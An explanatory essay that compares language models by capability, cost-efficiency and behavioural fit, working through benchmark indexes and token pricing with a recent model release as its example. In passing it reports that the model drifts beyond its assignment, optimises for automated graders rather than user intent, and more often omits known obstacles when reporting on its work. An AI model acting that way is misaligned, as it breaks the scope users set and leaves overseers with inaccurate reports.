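# What "better" means for a language model: capability, cost-efficiency and behavioural fit

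## Three different things people mean by a better model

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to read text and write replies. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models and release new versions every few months, either by training an existing model further or by training one from scratch. They nearly always call the new version better, which can mean that it solves harder problems, does the same work for less money, or works more closely to the way its user intended. A new version can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another.

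GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, scored higher than the previous version and cost less to run. But many early users found it harder to work with.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model "for your hardest projects" and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as the one for everyday work. Most of the evidence for Astra's strength comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models on equal or nearly equal terms. According to the summary of OpenAI's results in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional jobs, and its runs cost less than a third as much. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which covers scientific research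 workflows, it gained 9 percentage points, also at under a third of the cost. Astra was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. On the 25 public games, it needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline, according to *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* from the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (2026).

OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish, so those with competitors call for some caution. It put Astra 6.2 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. But Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the release, complained that the chart ran Fable at its most expensive setting for no apparent reason. Outside measurements put the two models closer together. Artificial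 Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked Astra 6.2 second to Fable 5.2 and 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on its composite index (one number computed from scores on many benchmarks). Mowshowitz noted that the two leading models tie at 62 when Fable runs at a more reasonable setting than its highest. Astra 6.2 did not improve on Artificial Analysis's index of coding work.

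The case on cost is stronger. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and companies bill by the token. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million it writes. Those prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The new version also tends to write less. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, said that it completed more than three times as many of Harvey's legal test tasks as GPT-6 Astra did, with 34.5% fewer output tokens. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but Artificial Analysis found the same tendency across its own tests. On a plot of score against cost per task, OpenAI's models make up most of the line along which no rival is both cheaper and at least as good.

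People also judge a model by what it is like to use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote when announcing the models that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Mowshowitz was harsher. He wrote that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles with the question "what did the user want me to do". In his view, it drifts beyond the assignment and is very good at producing what an automated grader would mark highly, which may not be what the person meant. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, gathered complaints from people with early access about unproductive loops, assignments that the models dropped halfway, and summaries that were needlessly hard to follow. One tester spent days trying to improve a piece of software and ended up with a slower or worse version. Theo Browne, another early tester, called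 it the worst model release in OpenAI's history.

Browne also praised Astra in a list that 凤凰网 printed. He called it an excellent reviewer that catches problems other models miss, world-class at 3D work and games, and absurdly good at operating a computer, and said it writes much better code than before. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Mowshowitz, found a behavioural gain too. Astra scored 37.6% on the "alignment" part of a test of professional work, against 9.3% for the next best model, largely because in healthcare and insurance tasks it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Someone running an insurance claims department might well find Astra the best-behaved model available.

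OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux offered another explanation for the bad reviews. The company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch, and he believed some reviewers had missed the changes. That probably explains some of the first-day reviews, but not Altman's remark, which was about the models as released. It is also hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's judgement ten days later that some people liked Astra but most did not.

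### Capability, cost-efficiency and behavioural fit

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions. People usually infer it from benchmark scores, which depend a good deal on those conditions.

One of those conditions is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, in billed tokens, before it answers. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave several models the same small job, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, at three effort levels. The two versions of Astra ran up these bills:

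| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37¢ | 11.55¢ |
| Extra high | 33.85¢ | 17.70¢ |
| Maximum | 63.21¢ | 88.71¢ |

All the drawings show a recognisable pelican on a bicycle. The 88.71-cent one has layered feathers and a trailing red scarf. The new version is much cheaper than the old at the two lower settings. At the maximum setting it costs 40% more, although each token costs less, because it writes more tokens. If output makes up nearly the whole bill, it writes about 22,000 tokens, compared with about 12,600 for the old version. These are single drawings, so the exact ratios mean little, but they show that the price and skill of "GPT-6.2 Astra" vary with the setting.

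The other condition is the model's scaffold, or harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that turn the model into an agent. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

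A capable model can still be a poor buy. A model that can untangle a disputed inheritance is a poor choice for telling a user when the clocks go back if the answer takes two dollars and ten minutes. Cost-efficiency is how much successful work a model delivers for the money and time spent, so the relevant figure is the cost of a finished job, including failures and retries. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that customers want this figure and that they learn little from the price of a token, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The argument suits a company selling expensive tokens, but it is right, and a reviewer with no stake in OpenAI's prices reached the same view from using the models. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了*, compared Astra with Fable 5.2. Their list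 prices are identical except for the discounted rate for reusing text the model has already processed, which is 20 cents per million tokens for Fable and 40 for Astra. Yet the reviewer found that Fable used up a usage allowance alarmingly fast, because it needs far more tokens to finish a task.

The opposite imbalance is just as common. A small model may sort a thousand customer emails by topic for a few cents but be very bad at answering one that threatens a lawsuit.

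Behavioural fit is how closely a model's behaviour matches what a given user and task need. It covers how much the model takes on, its tone, the length of its answers, its caution, and its candour about what went wrong. Suppose a tenant asks a model to correct the spelling in a letter to the landlord, and it returns the letter with perfect spelling, two new paragraphs and a threat of legal action. The model's English is good, but its behaviour is a poor fit because it changed more than the tenant asked.

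The definition refers to a "given user" because the same model can suit one person and not another. In the first week of September 2026, two experienced programmers reviewed GPT-6 Astra. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, made it his default for nearly everything and recommended it to almost anyone, saying that it answered in plain English and was much better at understanding what he intended. Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, called it incredibly impressive but said he did not know how to work with it for actual software engineering. He had let it run its own project, a new variant of the Python programming language, for 35 hours, and it used about 4 billion tokens without producing anything of value. Shumer mostly asked for what he needed, while Ronacher deliberately left every decision about the workflow to the model, which is a hard test and not how most people work. Their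 different experiences are what one should expect if fit depends on the model, the person and the task together, and a score for the model alone could not have predicted both.

When GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, Shumer called testing it awful and the model basically unusable, 凤凰网 reported. Over those ten weeks, Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index had risen and its price had fallen.

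### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

When, then, may one say that a model is better and leave it at that? Economists and engineers have a strict answer. Suppose a user cares about *n* qualities and can score every model on each, with higher numbers better (cost therefore enters with a minus sign). Write *a*ᵢ for model A's score on quality *i* and *b*ᵢ for model B's. Model A dominates model B if

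*a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for at least one *i*.

Model A dominates model B for a user if it is at least as good on every quality that matters to that user and better on at least one. Only then is A better without qualification. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. A user who moves from one model on the frontier to another can gain on one quality only by giving up something on another.

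One model sometimes dominates another. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task, so anyone who cares only about that score and that cost has no reason to keep using GPT-6 Astra. Neither of the two new models dominates the other on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark. Newsroom America reported that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra's higher score at about a fifth of the cost, so the choice depends on how much half a point is worth to the buyer.

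The more qualities a comparison includes, the less often one model is clearly better than another. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 2 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index at the same token prices, but 3 points less on the firm's coding index. The coding score dropped because the new version fell 14 points on one test, where it more often left key facts out of its answers. A programmer who depends on such answers cannot call the update simply better, though a novelist can. Ties aside, adding a quality to the list never removes a model from the frontier and may well add others, since a rival that failed to match a model on the shorter list must also fail on the longer one.

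GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor follow the same pattern. The new version dominates on the index, token price and coding score, because its index is higher, its tokens are cheaper and its coding score is level. It no longer dominates once candour is included. OpenAI's own evaluations found both new models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report on their work, a finding that Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the safety document published at launch. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of this kind, but this one weakness is enough to end the dominance for a user who hands over long jobs and relies on the report at the end.

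Published charts of the frontier have two axes, usually a score and a cost, so a model's place on the line shows only that no other plotted option does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A point can represent a single effort level of a model. Artificial Analysis, for example, places several effort levels of Astra and Sol on its coding frontier, each with its own score and cost. Choosing among the options on a frontier means weighing gains against losses, which requires some notion of utility, the net value of a model to a particular user.

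### Where the boundaries blur

The division into capability, cost-efficiency and behavioural fit is a tool for analysis, and some real failures belong to more than one category. For example, early testers of Astra complained about loops, and an agent that goes round in circles for an hour has failed to do the task, run up a bill and neglected to stop and ask. Trouble working out what the user wanted looks like poor fit, but inferring intent from a vague request is also a skill, and Shumer listed it among the things that big models do better.

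Factual questions test both capability and behaviour. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra behind only Fable 5.2 in how many it answers correctly, which is a measure of capability. It also reports that Astra has a "hallucination rate" of 59% at maximum effort, which measures how often the model guesses when it does not know the answer. Guessing is a behaviour, and a user might prefer a model that knows less but admits when it does not know.

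Such cases can often be sorted roughly by what fixes the fault. If a clearer instruction fixes it, the problem was mostly behavioural fit. If the model succeeds when given more tokens or more attempts, it has the capability and the problem is cost-efficiency. If neither helps, the fault is probably a limit of capability, at least with that scaffold.

Other people divide the subject differently. Mowshowitz divides it into intelligence and wisdom, and rates Astra very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. 数字生命卡兹克 divides it by kind of work and compares Astra to a pupil who excels in some subjects and neglects the rest, because it is strong at reviewing code but weak at communication, planning and visual taste. Speed, counted here under cost-efficiency, could be a separate category, and OpenAI sells a faster mode of both models, Ultrafast, as a separate feature. Safety could also be its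 own category. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model's ability to attack computer systems calls for special safeguards. Those safeguards also block some legitimate security testing, so greater capability has come with a worse fit for security researchers.

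## Capability: how many test scores become one number

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index than the model it replaced. To produce a figure like that, people write test questions, a program or another model marks the answers, the marks become a score on each benchmark, and a formula combines the scores into a composite index. The choices made at each step can change which model ranks first.

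### From a question to a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 jobs that a model does by typing commands into a computer. When the model stops, automatic tests check the result, and the attempt passes or fails. Artificial Analysis runs each job three times, and the score is the share of the 198 attempts that pass.

Other benchmarks have stricter marking. GDP.pdf tests models on questions about long professional documents, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. An answer earns credit only if it meets all the criteria for its task. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 13 only 34% of the time (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). In October 2026 the best score on this test was 33%, by Meta's Muse Wonder Full. A model with that score may still have got nearly everything right in nearly every document. The strict rule suits someone preparing a tax return better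 than someone looking for the main points of a report.

The score also depends on which questions are included. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra got 72% on those. If it also solved all 30 dropped problems, it would score 84% on the full set. Leaving out the easy problems separates the best models more clearly, but it also means that 72% is not the share of research physics problems the model can solve.

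### The Artificial Analysis index: a weighted average

The simplest way to combine scores is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, and the version now in use is 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The index still has nine parts. The method published for version 5.0.1 gives them these weights:

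| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete office tasks across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software in ways its maintainers would accept | 15% |
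| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do complex jobs on the command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts (10%) and avoid wrong guesses (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. Language models act as judges, checking each document against a list of requirements and comparing documents in pairs. The results become the rating, which rises with wins against strong opponents. To include it in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 at launch became 65.6%, which added 9.8 points to its score on the 100-point index. The divisor of 2,000 is a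 convention, and a smaller one would make the same difference in quality count for more.

The index also measures some aspects of behaviour. With a hallucination rate of 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra earns about 2 of the 5 points available for not guessing. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, no matter how much of the task it finished.

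The weights in the index are a judgement about what matters, and no measurement shows that coding should count for exactly as much as science. New tests and weights can change models' scores a lot. The best open-weight model, meaning one that its developer offers for anyone to download, was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (which its developer had not yet made available to download), does badly on two tests added in version 5, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. They account for nearly 7 of the 12 points between it and Claude Opus 5.5.

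Artificial Analysis has good reasons to keep changing the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September because it had become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. It has also moved towards private questions, since a model trained on a test's questions can score well from memory. Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. But the changes mean that the same score in two versions of the index can reflect different levels of capability. For example, GDP.pdf had a weight of 10% in version 4.3 and has 5% now.

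### The Epoch Capabilities Index: a fitted scale

A weighted average compares models fairly only if they have all taken the same tests. Otherwise, models that took easier tests would score higher. Giving every model the same tests is impractical when the models span several years, because old models were never run on the new tests and few people run new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

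Their solution estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how quickly the score climbs.

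Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML the exponent is −0.08 × 4.6, or about −0.37, and the expected score is 59%. On ARC-AGI the exponent is about −0.97, and the expected score is 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well when their capabilities are close to its difficulty, but poorly when they are all far above it or all far below it.

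The method compares models through overlapping tests, without filling in missing scores. Suppose models A and B both took test X, where A scored 30% and B 50%, and models B and C both took test Y, where B scored 30% and C 50%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts B about 8.5 points above A, and C about 8.5 points above B. C is then about 17 points above A, even though A and C took no test in common. The real calculation covers all the models and benchmarks at once and finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. The results are least certain where few models and tests overlap. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because hardly any model had yet done well on them.

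The scale also needs fixed points. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, as is done for temperature scales, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It places every other model relative to those two, with a range of plausible values around each estimate. On its own, an ECI of 150 means only that a model is about as capable as GPT-5.

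According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting it, Epoch AI adjusts scores for lucky guesses. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. If a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, only the highest counts, so the ECI reflects each model's best results. Artificial Analysis lists each effort level separately, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. A user who leaves the model on the lowest setting therefore gets much weaker performance than its highest score suggests.

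Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks partly acts as a weighting, since a collection full of coding tests will favour models that code well. Its index is therefore less objective than the lack of hand-set weights makes it look. Many of the scores also come from developers and outside leaderboards, which do not all run models with the same scaffold. Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself under common conditions, which is a real advantage when choosing among current models. The ECI is much better for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

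### Why one number works as well as it does

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same kind of data, a table of models and their benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores along which the models differ most. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and later components are defined the same way. The first component would capture nearly all the variation if the benchmarks measured the same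 skill, while no component would stand out if they measured unrelated skills.

The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and they were fairly even among the benchmarks that mattered most, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. So a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest, and the component looks like general capability.

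The second component was much smaller, barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, and negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The author had no name for it until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which Claude models did better than the ECI formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

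This is suggestive, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Claude's current profile may be different. Unlike the ECI, the analysis also had to fill in missing scores, using averages of the five most similar entries in the data. This probably makes the table look more regular than the full results would.

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks also point to a strong common factor. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. On this evidence, a mathematics test predicts how models rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts how they rank on another mathematics test.

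But Epoch AI warns that comparing models from a wide range of dates inflates such figures. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children aged three to sixteen because both rise with age, but the connection nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. One of the benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and practically any test would put those two in the same order. Choosing between two leading models released a month apart is more like comparing ten-year-olds, so 0.73 is too high for that choice, although nobody knows by how much.

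Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to deal with this by splitting models into periods and running the component analysis on each. With four older benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation, with models trained to reason step by step doing much better than others on some tests. The fall may be real, but these results can't establish it, for two reasons. The last group contains only four models, which can yield at most three components, so the first would take a large share even if the tests had nothing in common. The benchmarks were also getting too easy, and when every model scores above 90%, small chance differences decide their order, which is enough to lower the correlations between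 tests.

### Deep or contingent?

The Epoch AI essay on "Claudiness" offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores then rise together only because customers want all of these abilities and developers have the resources to work on them all at once.

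Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters to a user with an unusual task. Suppose a museum wants a model to catalogue eighteenth-century buttons. In a deep world, the model with the higher index is very likely the better cataloguer. In a contingent world, the index mostly reflects how much effort developers put into popular tasks, and no developer has worked on cataloguing buttons.

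The author takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for that view, although the data could turn out to help with other tasks too. A better test would be to find a benchmark of an unusual task that no model had trained on and see whether the scores follow the general factor. If they did, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests on which they do as expected, which would make capabilities look more contingent in the published record than they are.

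In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI tried replacing the ECI's single capability with four, partly to put people on the same scale as models. Their version scores each model separately on fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and skill at older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark draws on its own mix of the four, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so one number cannot represent both.

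The four-axis version predicted held-out scores better than the single scale did. It also changed the answer to whether models had overtaken people. At the end of August, the leading models were above every human group on the scientific axis but still below human experts on abstract puzzles. (GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came later.) The better predictions do not show that models have exactly these four abilities, however. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation did not produce a single set of axes until the researchers built in the expectation that experts would match or beat generalists and that new models would improve on older ones in the same family.

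### Does the number measure what its name says?

An index can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applies it to language models. Kearns points out that users want a model to file their taxes or teach their children, so they care whether it can do mathematics and do not really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

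A test score can misrepresent a model's capability for several reasons. The model may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may publish only favourable results. Rewording a question or changing the names in a maths problem can shift scores drastically. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of its original FrontierMath, so it now treats 57% as the highest possible score on that version.

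Averaging across many tests cancels out their faults if those faults are independent, as mistakes in answer keys probably are. But if developers train their models towards all the popular benchmarks, the errors are in the same direction and averaging does not remove them. Epoch AI reports some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

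Kearns found a different problem with the general factor: among models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, it appeared to be little more than a stand-in for model size. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, and a statistical method that doesn't account for size will make this pattern look like a general ability. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size affects several distinct capabilities, which in turn produce the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than the standard factor model and predicted results on new benchmarks better than methods based on size and principal components. However, it requires the size of each language model, which the leading commercial developers seldom publish.

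A more direct check is whether an index predicts something outside itself. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task takes people. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is decent evidence that combining tests helps, although the models again spanned several years. The current ECI can't be checked cleanly this way because Epoch AI has since added the time horizons to the index.

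Some researchers would give up on the single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an aggregate score depends on the benchmark as much as on the model, and so does not show what the model can or cannot do. Its alternative, ADeLe, rates the questions by what they demand. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a model's ratings on these scales don't change when other models join the comparison, whereas ECI values can shift. Each level also corresponds to a description of what the model can do. This is more useful than a total for a buyer with a specific task in mind, but eighteen numbers are harder to report briefly than one.

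### Equal totals, different models

Two invented models, P and Q, show how much a total can hide. The weights are those of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Benchmark | Weight | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 30 | 10 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 50 | 60 |
| The other seven, on average | 85% | 50 | 50 |
| **Index** | | **49** | **49** |

P earns 1.5 points from GDP.pdf, 5 from HLE-Diamond and 42.5 from the rest, while Q earns 0.5, 6 and 42.5, so both total 49. But an insurance office that needs complete answers from long policy documents would get them from P three times as often as from Q. GDP.pdf has a weight of only 5%, so a 20-point difference on it moves the index by one point, which Q offsets with slightly better exam results.

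The ECI hides such differences in another way. It gives two models with the same capability the same expected score on every benchmark, and treats any difference between their actual scores as noise. Before fitting the data, Epoch AI assumes that scores on a typical benchmark scatter by about 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%. With that much scatter, two equally capable models would score more than 14 points apart on about a third of such tests. Some of that gap is luck, but some of it may be a difference the user needs to know about. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and Artificial Analysis has indexes weighted for particular professions.

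Real models differ just as much. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. On CritPt's physics problems, Astra scored 72% and Opus 61%, even though Astra ran at a lower effort setting than it had for its index score. A physicist who chose by the index would have picked the weaker of the two at these problems. Six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite scoring 12 points below Opus on the index.

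## Cost: from the price of a token to the price of a finished task

The cost of a corrected spreadsheet or a working program depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds, as well as on the price of each token. When a person has to check the result, the checking can cost more than the tokens.

### The bill for one task

A model works on a task in one or more turns, reading some text and writing some text in each. New input is text it has not processed before, such as the user's question or a file it has just opened. Cached input is text from earlier turns that the company has kept in processed form and sells again at a steep discount. The model also writes reasoning tokens while it thinks, which the user usually cannot see, and answer tokens, which form the visible reply. Companies charge the output price for both. The cost of a task is therefore

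cost = sum over all turns of [new input × input price + cached input × cached price + (reasoning + answer) × output price].

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output. Suppose it gets a 1,000-token question and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. The question costs 0.8 cents, the reasoning 12 cents and the answer 2 cents, for a total of 14.8 cents. The reasoning, which the user doesn't see, costs six times as much as the answer.

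An agent's bill is different because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Suppose it works for 30 turns, reading 2,000 new tokens and writing 500 in each. Over the whole job, it rereads about 1.09 million tokens, which costs 44 cents at the cached price of 40 cents per million. New input adds 48 cents and output adds 60 cents, for a total of $1.52. Without the discount on cached text, the total would be $9.78. A 60-turn job costs $3.93, well over twice as much, because rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

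Real agents follow the same pattern. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code with a model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers examined more closely, rereading cached text was the largest cost at every stage, even though cached tokens have the lowest price.

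Some companies, including Anthropic, also charge for storing text in the cache, at a rate separate from their input and output prices. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models long scientific tasks, and this charge made up 74% of the bill for Claude Fable 5.1.

### Why the list price does not predict the bill

The formula multiplies prices by quantities, but a price list contains only the prices. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model with the lower list price costs more to use. They ran eight reasoning models on 12 tasks, including contest mathematics, science questions, programming and agent work, and compared every pair of models on each task. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more, up to 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's,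 but it cost 38% more across all the tasks.

Chen and colleagues define the list price as the input price plus the output price. This is crude because the ratio of input to output varies widely between tasks, and some of the reversals may come from the definition. The Gemini example does not, because Gemini 3 Flash was 80% cheaper on both input and output. The 28-fold figure needs more care because, in the first version of the study, it came from comparing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 running without extended reasoning, on a test of general knowledge. Between two models that were both reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on the same test, which is still a large reversal for a model with less than a quarter of the list price.

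The researchers traced the reversals mainly to how much the models reasoned and, for agents, how many turns they took. On the same question, one model may write ten times as many reasoning tokens as another. In an example from the first version of the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a contest problem about a lottery, using much the same method, but GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini wrote 11,749. Their visible answers were almost equally long, but GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents and Gemini's cost 3.7 cents. The first version covered nine tasks, and when Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of the bills, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs.

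A buyer also cannot apply one fixed correction to the price list, because the ranking of models by cost changes with the task. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.2 cost $69 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41. On contest mathematics, GPT-5.2 cost $6 and Opus cost $9.

The same thing happens with much smaller jobs. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. While developing it, the researchers tested eight models on tool calls, such as placing an order for shares. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lowest list price of the eight but cost 23% more per request than GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.3-chat cost 42% less per request than GPT-5.4, although its list prices were only 30% lower for input and 7% lower for output. It was also slightly more accurate (75.6% against 74.6%).

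A model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and a new tokenizer may cut the same text into more of them. *How Agentic Work Broke Token Pricing*, from the newsletter upcurious, reports that such a change raised bills for Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 35% while the list price stayed the same.

A user can avoid most of this problem by running the candidate models on a sample of real tasks and comparing the costs. That gives a decent estimate of the average cost, but the next task may cost far more or less. Chen and colleagues gave three models the same contest problems six times each. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many. For the agents that Bai and colleagues studied, the most expensive of four runs at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

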